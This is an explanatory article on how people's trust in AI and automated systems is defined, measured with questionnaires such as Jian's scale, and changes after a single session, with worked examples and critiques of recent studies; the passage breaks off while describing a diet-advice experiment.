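# Trust in AI outputs after a single session, and the validation that would justify more

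## What do trust, reliance and calibration mean?

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Researchers measure how much people trust automated systems, including AI systems, and ask whether that trust fits what the systems can do. In practice, this question often comes up after someone has used a system only briefly. For example, a claims handler at an insurance company spends an hour with a new AI system. It recommends paying or refusing each of thirty claims, and all thirty recommendations look correct to her. Her manager then asks whether she could check the system less from now on.

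The manager's question combines three things. The handler's trust is an attitude, which she can report on a questionnaire. Her behaviour is what she does with a recommendation, and an observer can record whether she approves it unread, looks up the policy or overrules it. How often the recommendations are right depends on the system and the claims it handles, not on her opinion. Her trust may not match her behaviour or the system's accuracy. She may trust the system and still check every claim because company rules require it, or doubt it and approve its recommendations because forty more claims are waiting. She may also have missed a mistake, and even if all thirty recommendations were correct, the system's error rate could still be several per cent.

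### Trust, reliance and reliability

*Trust in automation* (2004), a review by John Lee and Katrina See of research on trust between people and trust in machines, gives a widely used definition of trust. It is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, meaning they can come to harm. The agent can be a machine or another person. The handler faces both uncertainty and vulnerability. She cannot tell at a glance whether a recommendation is right, and she is the operator, the person who uses the system's outputs to do a job and answers for the result. If she could see every error immediately, or if errors harmed nobody, she would have little need for trust in this sense.

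Other scholars place trust closer to action. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and Lee and See describe that definition as the most widely accepted. But willingness is an intention, and Lee and See prefer to keep intentions separate from attitudes. In the social psychology framework they use, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, the handler believes that the system was right thirty times, comes to trust it, intends to stop opening the policy documents, and then stops opening them. Other influences can interrupt this sequence. An operator may intend to use a machine but lack the time to set it up, or find that the setup takes more effort than the machine saves. Confidence in one's own skill also matters. In experiments that Lee and See review, operators who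 were sure of themselves and had little trust in the machine tended to work by hand.

Reliance, the behaviour at the end of the sequence, is what the operator does with an output, such as following, checking or overriding it. A trust rating is evidence about reliance only to the extent that the two correlate. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) write in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* that they generally do, but that the strength of the relationship varies widely. Reliability is a property of the system and means the share of its outputs that are correct on a stated kind of task.

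Trust and reliance also affect each other. An operator who never uses a system learns little about it, so her trust has no chance to grow. An operator who trusts it highly may watch it less, and then, as Lee and See point out, her trust can keep growing even though the system occasionally fails. The handler with thirty claims has only as many observations of the system as files she opened, so if she opened five and accepted the rest without checking, she has five observations rather than thirty.

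### Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

Suppose that the insurer audits a large number of recommendations and finds that 90 in every 100 are correct. It then asks its handlers how many of the next 100 they expect to be correct. A handler who answers 90 has calibrated trust: her trust matches the system's reliability on the task. A handler who answers 99 overtrusts the system, since she expects one error where about ten will come. A handler who answers 70 undertrusts it, and may spend her time hunting for twenty errors that do not exist. (Lee and See's own word for undertrust is "distrust".)

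A person's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong for particular tasks. Suppose the system gets 780 of 800 routine claims right but only 120 of 200 claims concerning treatment abroad, so that it is right on 900 of 1,000 overall. A handler who expects 90% everywhere is calibrated on average, but she undertrusts the system on routine claims, where it reaches 97.5%, and overtrusts it on foreign ones, where it reaches 60% and makes 80 of its 100 errors. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks functional specificity, because she trusts the system as a whole without regard to what it is doing. They also use the term resolution for the degree to which trust reflects differences in capability. A handler who expects 92% on routine claims and 85% on foreign ones has noticed the difference, but her trust has poor resolution because it differs by only seven points where reliability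 differs by 37.5.

Such comparisons require trust and reliability to be measured in the same unit. Most trust questionnaires ask for agreement on a five- or seven-point scale, and a rating of 6 out of 7 cannot be converted into a measure of overtrust. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, propose a way around this problem. They surveyed 938 people who had watched short videos about facial recognition in either policing or payments and then chose one of seven phrases to describe their trust. The researchers treated the highest answer, complete trust, as a sign of possible overtrust and the two lowest as undertrust, because they held that trust should generally be moderate to high. They did not measure how accurate either technology was. Yet complete trust can be well calibrated, as it is for a pocket calculator, and even moderate trust is too much if a system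 is usually wrong. The labels therefore cannot establish that someone overtrusts a technology, but they can flag ratings worth a closer look, which is close to the use the researchers recommend.

Miscalibrated trust matters because it can lead to misuse (relying on a machine inappropriately) or disuse (rejecting a capable one). Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, undermining the controllers' potential benefits.

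Automation bias is a form of misuse that *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes as deferring to a system's outputs even when contradictory evidence is available. The claims handler shows this bias if she approves a payment even though the file in front of her records that the policy has lapsed. Following a wrong output is an error of commission, and overlooking a problem because the system raised no alarm is an error of omission.

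Automation bias concerns what people do, whereas overtrust concerns what they expect, and either can occur without the other, partly because of how people divide their attention. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who had to monitor a highly reliable machine alongside other tasks were poor at detecting its failures, while people who had nothing else to do detected almost all of them. Later experiments with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults had the same results. Lee and See mention excessive trust as one explanation, but also that operators may have been sensibly weighing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. If so, the missed failures resulted from a reasonable policy, and a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the cause.

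### What one session can change

The handler already had opinions before her first claim. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review that is also called *Trust in automation*, sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers: dispositional, situational and learned. They drew on 127 studies, from papers dated between January 2002 and June 2013, in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal. Researchers still use this division, though it rests on experiments older than today's AI systems.

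Dispositional trust, which many authors call the propensity to trust, is a person's general tendency to trust machines before encountering a particular one. *Trust in automated vehicles* treats it as a stable trait and lists age, gender, culture and personality among the influences on it. It is only relatively stable, however. Lee and See report that scores on a questionnaire about trust in other people, taken seven months apart, correlated at 0.56. A correlation of 1 would mean that the earlier scores predicted the later ones exactly, and 0 would mean that they didn't help predict them.

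Situational trust depends on the circumstances of the moment. For somebody in an automated car, these include the weather, the light, the state of the road, whether the car is overtaking, and the person's self-confidence. For the claims handler, they might include a backlog or an unfamiliar type of claim. Her situational trust can change within minutes and change back, even if she has learned nothing new about the system.

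Learned trust is based on knowledge of the particular system, and Hoff and Bashir divide it into two types. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains that initial learned trust exists before a person interacts with the system, while dynamic learned trust forms during the interaction. The handler's initial learned trust was shaped by what she heard from colleagues, and her assessment of the thirty recommendations then shaped her dynamic learned trust.

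A single session mainly changes dynamic learned trust. An hour is unlikely to change a lifelong disposition much, and initial learned trust is by definition formed before the first output appears. What the operator retains from the session becomes part of the initial learned trust she brings to the next one.

A rating at the end of the hour mixes all these layers. Suppose the handler gives the system 6 out of 7. The thirty recommendations added nothing to her trust if she would have given it 6 beforehand, and a great deal if she would have given it 3. A colleague who is wary of machines in general might watch the same recommendations and give it 4. If the manager compares only the final ratings, he or she would learn more about the two handlers than about the system.

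### How a session study works

For this reason, researchers usually measure trust before and after use. Participants receive a briefing on the task and the system, fill in a questionnaire, work through a series of trials and fill in the questionnaire again. A trial is one task on which the system gives one output. A session is one continuous sitting, usually between ten minutes and two hours. In experiments with simulated systems, the researchers set how often the system fails, so they know its reliability in a way that the handler's manager does not.

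The briefing is a source of trust. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators read a description of what the automation was for and began with high trust in its purpose, before they had much experience of its performance. Participants in two studies may therefore start with different levels of trust if they are briefed differently.

*The Interaction Gap*, by Hunter, Konishi and colleagues, is an example of this design. People supervised a simulated self-driving car, and the researchers analysed data from 25 of them. Each session took about 45 minutes and consisted of a tutorial and four drives of about seven minutes each, with a 12-item trust questionnaire in the pauses. Every drive had ten intersections. The researchers set the car's reliability at 100%, 80% or 60% by having it stop smoothly at ten, eight or six of them and abruptly at the rest. Participants came back a week later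 for a second session. The researchers used the trust rating after the tutorial as their baseline, so the baseline already includes some use of the car.

Other studies measure trust more often. *Do I Trust a Machine?* describes an experiment in which 22 people worked on a fictional factory production line with four automated systems of differing accuracy, for 30 trials each. They rated their trust after every trial, and the researchers separately counted how often they followed the system's suggestion. This measures both trust and reliance for the same person at the same moment. The count alone doesn't show whether people relied on the system at the right times, since someone who follows 90% of suggestions may have rejected either correct or incorrect ones.

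Researchers usually report two statistics for such studies. One is the standardised effect size, written *d*, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their mean. If average trust rises from 4.5 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.0, *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that the average person after the session trusts the system more than about 69% of people did before it.

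The division lets readers compare studies that used different scales, but the result depends on the divisor. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of people's individual changes instead of that of the ratings. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.63, the same half-point rise gives a *d* of 0.79. *d* also doesn't measure calibration, since it can be the same whether trust moves towards the system's reliability or away from it.

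A confidence interval expresses how precisely a study has estimated its result. Beltrão and colleagues give the common formula for a 95% interval around a mean:

mean ± 1.96 × standard error

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For the half-point rise above, with changes that have a standard deviation of 0.63, a study of 25 people has a standard error of about 0.13 and an interval from 0.25 to 0.75. With 100 people, four times as many, the interval is half as wide, from 0.38 to 0.62. (For small samples, statisticians use a multiplier slightly above 1.96.) The 95% means that if researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no change.

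Hunter and colleagues calculated such an interval for the correlation between the change in each person's trust during the first session and the change over the following week. The correlation was −0.57, meaning that people whose trust had risen tended to lose some of the gain, and people whose trust had fallen tended to recover. The 95% interval runs from −0.79 to −0.23, which is evidence against a correlation of zero but leaves open whether the relation is weak or strong. The interval accounts for chance in who took part, but not for a problem with the comparison itself, which uses the rating from the end of the first session to calculate both changes. If someone marked that rating too high, both her rise and her later fall look too large, which pushes the correlation below zero even if her trust never changed. More participants would narrow the interval but would not remove this distortion.

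## How is trust in an AI system measured?

The accuracy of a trust rating depends partly on the questionnaire, and researchers have many to choose from. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Kohn and colleagues (2021) reviewed trust measures and found 30 separate scales, along with many single questions that researchers had written for their own studies.

### The main questionnaires

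Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used scale in 2000. It has twelve statements about "the system", which respondents rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". The researchers derived the statements from words that people associate with trust. They used cluster analysis, a statistical method for sorting similar items, to divide the words into a trust group and a distrust group. Ratings of the two groups had correlations of about −0.95, so the researchers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension.

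The original paper offers little evidence that the scale works. It doesn't define trust and reports no test of internal consistency or validity, according to the *Trust in Automation* (2025) entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction. People rated words during development, but the published questionnaire uses sentences, and the database's reviewers found it unclear whether anyone had tried out the sentences.

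Moritz Körber presented a longer questionnaire at a 2018 congress. He cut an initial 57 statements to 19, which respondents rate on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The statements form six subscales. Six statements concern the system's reliability and competence ("The system works reliably"), and four concern whether it is understandable and predictable. Two ask about the developers' intentions ("The developers are trustworthy"), two about familiarity with similar systems, and three about the propensity to trust automated systems in general. Only two are about trust in the system itself ("I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system"). An average of all 19 would therefore mix the claims handler's opinion of this system with her general disposition and her past experience of other systems. A researcher who wants to find out what a session changed needs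 to score the subscales separately.

According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) entry, Körber defined trust and tested the questionnaire's internal consistency and validity, but two of the items were added after the analysis.

Jian's and Körber's scales are both called "Trust in Automation", and researchers abbreviate both as TiA or TIA. A TiA score of 4.2 is barely above the midpoint on Jian's seven-point scale, but close to the top of Körber's five-point scale. Sometimes the details of a study reveal which scale it used. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) lists familiarity and propensity to trust among its TiA subscales, so it must have used Körber's.

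Madsen and Gregor's human-computer trust scale, also from 2000, is for systems that advise people on decisions. It has 25 statements in five groups. Three cover the user's judgement of the system's reliability, its technical competence and how well she understands it. The other two, faith and personal attachment, are closer to feelings. Faith means believing the system's advice even when unsure that it is right, and personal attachment includes the loss a user would feel if the system disappeared. The claims handler might be attached to a system because it saves her an hour a day, whatever its error rate. The Human-Computer Trust Scale that Beltrão and colleagues used has almost the same name but is a different questionnaire, with nine statements about competence, benevolence, risk and legal protection.

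Researchers who want to follow trust from one trial to the next often use a single rating instead. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Moray with a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, in which operators rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. Jian's 12-item scale would have required 720 answers from each operator. But with a single rating, there are no other answers to offset a careless one.

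*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) measured trust with two questionnaire scales after people had worked with a robot, and cautions that such scales may miss changes from moment to moment. If the handler's trust drops after an error on the tenth claim and recovers by the thirtieth, a questionnaire at the end of the session won't show the drop.

### Scoring Jian's scale

Suppose the claims handler fills in Jian's scale after her thirty claims, and a colleague who distrusts the system fills it in too. Agreement with a distrust statement indicates low trust, so the researcher has to reverse the answers to those statements before averaging. On a scale from 1 to 7, the reversed answer is 8 minus the original, so 1 becomes 7 and 3 becomes 5.

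| Statement (shortened) | Handler's answer | Handler, items 1–5 reversed | Colleague's answer | Colleague, items 1–5 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deceptive | 1 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 2. Underhanded | 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3. Suspicious of it | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 4. Wary of it | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 5. Harmful outcome | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 6. Confident in it | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 7. Provides security | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
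| 8. Has integrity | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 9. Dependable | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 10. Reliable | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 11. Can trust it | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 12. Familiar with it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 45 | 67 | 45 | 29 |
| Mean | 3.75 | 5.58 | 3.75 | 2.42 |

The handler scores 5.58 and her colleague 2.42. If the researcher forgets the reversal, both score 3.75, even though their opinions are opposite.

The same mistake makes changes in trust over time look smaller. Suppose the handler's trust grows, and on her next questionnaire she marks every trust statement one point higher and every distrust statement one point lower. Her correct score rises by one point. Without the reversal, the seven increases and five decreases nearly cancel out, and her score rises by only 0.17.

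Failure to reverse the scores of negative statements is harder to notice in some questionnaires. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) combined Jian's scale with a six-item questionnaire on the propensity to trust machines, in which only one statement is negative: "For the most part I distrust machines". Someone with the greatest possible propensity to trust gives that statement a 1 and the other five a 5. The correct mean is 5, but the mean without reversal is 4.33, which looks plausible.

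Readers also need to check which end of a scale means high trust. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025), people rated the trustworthiness of image classifiers on a six-point scale where 1 meant complete agreement, so a lower number meant more trust.

### Internal consistency, test-retest reliability and validity

Internal consistency is the degree to which a person's answers to different statements agree. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which in its simplest form depends on the number of statements, *k*, and the average correlation between pairs of them, *r*:

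alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Alpha is 0.92 for twelve statements with an average correlation of 0.5, and 0.75 for three statements with the same average correlation. A long questionnaire can therefore reach a high alpha even if the answers to its statements correlate only moderately. Researchers commonly accept values above 0.7. An unexpectedly low alpha can also be a sign that someone forgot to reverse the scores for the distrust statements, because unreversed scores correlate negatively with the rest.

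*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* found that Jian's scale had high internal consistency, with alphas of 0.94 and 0.95 across four experiments. Abarca and colleagues gave four of Körber's subscales to 20 people, found an alpha of only 0.60, and called for caution in interpreting the answers. But there is no strong reason for answers about familiarity with similar systems to agree with answers about the predictability of the system being rated.

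Test-retest reliability is the correlation between scores from the same people on two occasions, when nothing has happened in between that should change their trust. This is hard to measure for trust in a particular system, because using the system changes trust. Researchers would have to leave a gap without use, such as the week between the two sessions in the driving experiment by Hunter and colleagues. The two large recent tests of Jian's scale, *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* and *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025), report internal consistency rather than test-retest reliability.

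A questionnaire can be consistent and stable yet measure the wrong thing, so researchers also test its validity, meaning whether scores reflect trust and not, say, general optimism. One test is whether people give higher scores to systems that deserve more trust. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 US residents two short videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and one of the two systems failed. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Whether the system failed accounted for about 45% of the variance in trust scores. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, 540 people across two experiments read descriptions of systems that performed well or badly, or acted with or without integrity. The differences in trust were very large, with *d* between 1.5 and 2.5.

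These tests show that Jian's scale can distinguish a good system from an obviously bad one. The difference between claims systems that are right 90% and 97% of the time is much subtler, and no participant used the system they were rating.

Another test of validity is whether scores predict something that trust should influence. In the same two experiments, statistical models that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variance in people's intentions to use the systems. However, respondents rated those intentions immediately after rating their trust, on a similar seven-point scale, using statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation." Some of the relationship may therefore come from people answering similar questions in similar ways. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* recommends further tests with actual behaviour.

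### One score or two?

The same studies differ on how to score Jian's scale. Scharowski and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether the correlations among answers fit a proposed structure. A single dimension running from distrust to trust fitted badly. Two separate but related dimensions fitted better, although one of the three main measures of fit still missed its target (0.103, where below 0.06 counts as good). They advise averaging items 1–5, without reversing them, for a distrust score and items 6–12 for a trust score. Scored this way, the handler has 1.80 for distrust and 5.14 for trust, and her colleague has 5.60 and 2.43. A report from the US Army Research Laboratory also used a two-factor model to re-analyse data on trust in machines.

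*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also found two factors, but kept the single score because answers to all twelve statements were so consistent. It suggests the second factor might arise merely from the negative wording of five statements. All the distrust statements in Jian's scale are worded negatively, so the two factors alone can't show whether trust and distrust really differ. Scharowski and colleagues have some additional evidence that they do, because positive emotions were moderately related to trust but only weakly to distrust.

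A careful operator may be confident in a system and still wary of it, as an auditor can be wary of a well-run company. A single score counts her wariness against her trust, even if it is what makes her check the difficult claims. Separate scores for trust and wariness record both, and anyone who wants a single score can still calculate it from them.

### How large must a change be?

Suppose the handler scores 5.0 before a session and 5.5 after. Her trust may have grown, or she may have answered slightly differently for no particular reason. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how much scores vary when trust stays the same.

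The standard error of measurement estimates this variation for a single score. It depends on the standard deviation of scores across people (SD) and the test-retest coefficient. For illustration, take an SD of 0.8 and a coefficient of 0.91:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − coefficient) = 0.8 × √0.09 = 0.24

A change involves two scores, each with its own error. Independent errors combine by their squares, so the error of the difference is √2 times larger, about 0.34. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the smallest change that exceeds what would occur by chance in 95% of cases:

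smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × 0.24 ≈ 0.67

The handler's half-point rise is below this limit. On a twelve-item scale, a change of 0.67 is equivalent to eight answers moving one point in the same direction. If forty handlers filled in the questionnaire twice with no change in their trust, about two would still exceed the limit by chance.

The calculation needs a test-retest coefficient because it concerns differences between occasions, whereas alpha is calculated from answers given on a single occasion. If the handler is tired on Monday and marks everything slightly lower, her answers still agree with one another, and alpha stays high. She has to complete the questionnaire again on another day to show that her score depends on the day. Using an alpha of 0.94 in place of the coefficient would give a smallest detectable change of 0.54, which is too small if the true coefficient is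 0.91. With a coefficient of 0.80, the smallest detectable change would be 0.99.

The SD matters just as much. An SD of 0.8 is low compared with those in Scharowski and colleagues' study, where trust scores had SDs of about 1.2 to 1.3 among people who had watched the same video. With an SD of 1.3 and a coefficient of 0.91, a person's score would have to change by about 1.08 points.

Group averages can reveal much smaller changes than individual scores can, because individual errors partly cancel out. In the earlier example of 100 people whose changes had a standard deviation of 0.63, an average shift of 0.13 would be enough to rule out zero at the 95% level. A study can therefore establish that trust rose by 0.2 points in a group even if it cannot show that any particular person's trust rose. A manager who applies the group limit to one handler's questionnaire is using a threshold that is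 too small.

### Item order, altered wording and short forms

Besides random error, a questionnaire can have a bias that pushes everyone's answers in the same direction. Jian's scale begins with all five distrust statements, so respondents consider whether the system is deceptive and harmful before they reach anything favourable. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019), Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the scale in its original form is skewed towards positive ratings. This may be a contrast effect, in which people feel more favourable towards the system after rejecting a series of accusations against it.

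Such a bias cancels out in a comparison of the same people before and after a session if it is equally large both times. It distorts a comparison with a study that presented the statements in random order. It would also distort a rule based on the score itself, such as "reduce checking when trust reaches 5.5", since some handlers would reach 5.5 only because of the order of the statements. Randomising the order for each respondent would prevent any one order from favouring the system.

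Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI modify the questionnaires they use, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of how researchers use Jian's scale, warns that altering a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it. Evidence about the original may not apply to the altered version, because people may judge "the artificial intelligence" differently from "the system".

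Another reason to alter a scale is to shorten it. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* proposes a version with three of Jian's statements, about being confident in the system, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. In two tests, with 182 and 180 people, both the short and full scales distinguished between more and less trustworthy AI assistants. In the first test, the short scale predicted intentions nearly as well as the full one, with a standardised coefficient of 0.75 against 0.83.

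The short form had an alpha of 0.97. By the formula above, three statements can reach that only if they correlate at about 0.92, so respondents treated them as nearly the same question. That makes the short form a practical replacement for a single rating after each trial, but it covers less than the full scale. It has no statement about integrity, although scores did fall when the assistant lacked integrity. It also has no distrust statements, which removes the risk of forgetting to reverse their scores but means a researcher cannot spot a respondent who ticks 6 for everything without reading.

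### Can a score serve as a threshold for reliance?

Beltrão and colleagues proposed thresholds for the nine-item Human-Computer Trust Scale, which runs from 1 to 5. Scores of 2.30 or lower indicate undertrust, 2.31 to 3.60 adequate trust, and 3.61 or higher overtrust.

The researchers derived these limits from the phrases people chose to describe their trust. Some neighbouring phrases had indistinguishable average scores, so the researchers merged the seven answers into four groups, from complete distrust to complete trust. They then calculated a 95% confidence interval around each group's average. The limit for undertrust is the upper end of the lowest group's interval, 2.28, after rounding, and the limit for overtrust is the lower end of the highest group's interval, 3.60.

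But individual scores are far more spread out than these intervals. In the larger of the two surveys, the complete-trust group averaged 3.68, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, calculated from the published standard error and group size. If the scores follow a bell curve, more than 40% of that group scored in the "adequate" range, and about one in six people in the moderate-trust group scored in the "overtrust" range. The limits therefore often put people in a category that contradicts their own description of their trust.

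The questionnaire also mixes opinions of the system's competence with opinions about risk and legal protection. Two of the nine statements are about risk, and agreeing with them lowers the trust score. Suppose a handler answers 4 to all seven positive statements. If she thinks the system carries little risk and answers 2 to both risk statements, her score is 4.0, which counts as overtrust. If she answers 4 to them, her score is 3.56, which counts as adequate, even though her opinion of the system's competence is the same. Two other statements are about legal protection, so a new law could move her score across the limit without any change in the system's accuracy.

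Beltrão and colleagues acknowledge that setting such limits requires much subjective judgement and call for tests in a wider range of fields.

A threshold on any other trust scale would have similar problems. The handler's score of 5.58 on Jian's scale, with the standard error of 0.24 assumed above, is compatible with a true score from about 5.1 to 6.1, so it could not show whether she is above or below a limit of 5.5. Even a perfectly precise questionnaire would not detect a change in the system itself. If an audit finds that the system's reliability has fallen from 97% to 80%, the same score of 5.58 may now indicate overtrust, even if it was reasonable before.

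An insurer could try to establish a threshold for its own system by inserting known errors among the claims, recording which handlers caught them, and looking for the trust score above which handlers missed too many. But it would then already know how many errors each of those handlers caught, which is what it wanted the score to predict. The threshold would be useful only for untested handlers, and only while the system and the mix of claims stayed the same.

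## How much trust do people report after one session, and how far has it moved?

Three recent studies asked professional operators to rate their trust in an automated or AI system after a single session. None measured that trust beforehand, so at best they show how much trust operators reported, not how far it had moved. Evidence about how trust changes comes from drivers, online workers and other volunteers.

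### Ratings from professional operators

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of seafarers and nautical students about an assistant that advises on avoiding collisions. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it. About half of those 66 were captains or officers of the watch, who are in charge of navigation on a ship's bridge, and 31 reported more than six years at sea.

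One of the survey's two scenarios was a clear encounter between ships, and the other was crowded traffic with four additional vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy. Participants looked at still images of a chart display and ship-tracking data and wrote down what they would do. They then saw the images again with the assistant's decision and how important speed and rudder were in reaching it. The researchers had prepared this advice themselves rather than using a working assistant, and all of it was correct. After each scenario, participants filled in a version of Jian's trust scale shortened to 11 statements, with five answer options instead of seven.

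The ratings were neutral to mildly favourable. The median answer was 2 (mild disagreement) for the distrust statements and 3 (neutral) for the trust statements. A person who gave those answers would score 3.45 out of 5 with the distrust statements reverse-scored, a little above the midpoint of 3.

Trust did not differ significantly between the scenarios (*p* = 0.936). A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the scenarios had no real effect on trust, and researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05.

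Jirak and colleagues describe their scoring inconsistently. They write that they reversed items 6–11 so that higher scores would always mean more trust, but those items are the trust statements, and the paper describes items 1–5 as the negative ones. Reversing items 6–11 would turn the total into a measure of distrust.

This inconsistency changes little, because reversing a five-point scale leaves a median of 3 unchanged, and a test for a difference between scenarios gives the same *p*-value whether the totals measure trust or distrust. Cronbach's alpha was above 0.9 in both scenarios, which suggests that the researchers correctly reversed only one of the two groups of statements. The *p*-value of 0.936 is more worrying because it is identical to the alpha for the crowded scenario, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

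Even if the *p*-value is right, participants in the survey had little reason to change their ratings, because the assistant was correct in both scenarios. The questionnaire at the start measured anxiety about technology, not trust in the assistant, so a captain who later rated their trust at 3.5 might have started at 2.5 or 4.5. The ratings could also be too high if the 100 people who dropped out were more likely to dislike the idea of such an assistant.

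In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) used a more realistic task. They asked 22 US Army drone operators to control the sensors of a simulated Gray Eagle drone for 60 minutes and search for a target in an area full of civilians. An automated aid alerted the operators to possible enemy vehicles, and they had to confirm or deny each one. The alerts were correct 90% of the time for 11 operators and 70% of the time for the other 11.

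The operators rated their trust only after the mission, on Jian's scale and on Madsen and Gregor's. The two groups did not differ significantly on either. For Jian's scale, Wilson and colleagues report *t* = 3.0 and *p* = 0.77, which cannot both be right. In groups of this size, a *t* of 3.0 gives a *p* of about 0.007 and an effect size (*d*) of 1.28, while a *t* of 0.30 gives a *p* of 0.77 and a *d* of 0.13. They also report an effect size below 0.2, so the decimal point in *t* is probably misplaced.

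After an hour, operators whose aid raised three times as many false alarms reported about as much trust as the others, but the study was too small to show that professionals cannot tell a 90% aid from a 70% one. The researchers had planned for 34 people and expected a very large difference (*d* = 1.0) before the pandemic disrupted recruitment. With 22 people, they had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a medium difference.

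There is some evidence that the operators noticed the aid's accuracy. Those with the 90% aid agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. But the two questionnaires contain 37 statements, and about two would pass a 5% test by chance. Wilson and colleagues also report that accuracy affected trust most among the most tired operators, but that analysis divided 22 people among two aids and three levels of fatigue, an average of fewer than four people per group.

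Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, had a much smaller sample of three experienced press-line operators at a car manufacturer. Studies this small can establish little. The operators dealt with four simulated machine faults using two interfaces, one with only warnings and error codes and one that added causes, indications of confidence and recommended actions. They filled in Jian's trust scale, but the paper does not report any trust scores.

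Apak calls the study exploratory and acknowledges that the differences are not statistically validated, yet concludes that explainable outputs support better calibrated trust. Even if all three operators had trusted the explanatory interface more, the result could be chance. If the interface made no difference, all three would still favour the same one one time in four, as often as three tossed coins all land on the same side. The operators also met the same faults with both interfaces, so practice could explain part of any difference.

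### Studies that measured trust before and after

Kim and Park (2025), in *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance*, tested a driving assistant built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The 45 participants, who all had at least five years of driving experience, filled in Körber's 19-item questionnaire before seeing anything of the assistant. They then looked at images and videos of three dangerous situations (an abrupt lane change, a rollover and a collision in snow), described each one and proposed at least two responses. Finally, they read what the assistant had written about the same situations and filled in the questionnaire again. They never drove with the assistant or acted on its advice.

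Average trust rose from 50.70 to 59.97, with a 95% confidence interval for the rise from 5.55 to 12.98. Kim and Park do not state the range of the scale. The scores cannot be plain totals of the 19 answers, which would run from 19 to 95, because the average of 45 whole-number totals must be a multiple of 1/45. The nearest possible values to 50.70 are 50.69 and 50.71. Both reported averages are possible if the researchers rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 100, which also fits their description of the change in "percentage points". On that reading, trust rose from 3.03 to 3.40 on the original five-point scale.

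The starting value is almost exactly the midpoint, which people might be expected to choose when asked to rate whether an unfamiliar system works reliably. Some of the rise may therefore come from people who had no opinion and then formed one.

In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 60 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. In a session of about an hour, participants talked to a chatbot about a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project. They could adjust its personality with sliders, for example by making it more decent or less neurotic. Average trust on a five-point scale rose from 3.57 before the session to 3.85 after it, an increase of 0.28 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.40).

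The paper reports a *t* of 4.49 but no *d*. For changes within the same people, *d* is *t* divided by the square root of the number of people:

*d* = 4.49 / √60 ≈ 0.58

Conversations about nightmares have no answer key, so the study cannot show whether the chatbot deserved the extra trust.

In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), trust moved in the opposite direction. The researchers showed 20 pairs of meals to 108 Prolific workers without medical expertise in diabetes and asked them to choose the better meal in each pair for a person with type 2 diabetes. For each pair, participants decided alone, then saw the AI's choice, and then received extra help that depended on which of six groups of 18 they were in. One group read a written explanation, for example, and another saw how confident the AI was. The AI was right in 1,674 of 2,160 cases, or 77.5%.

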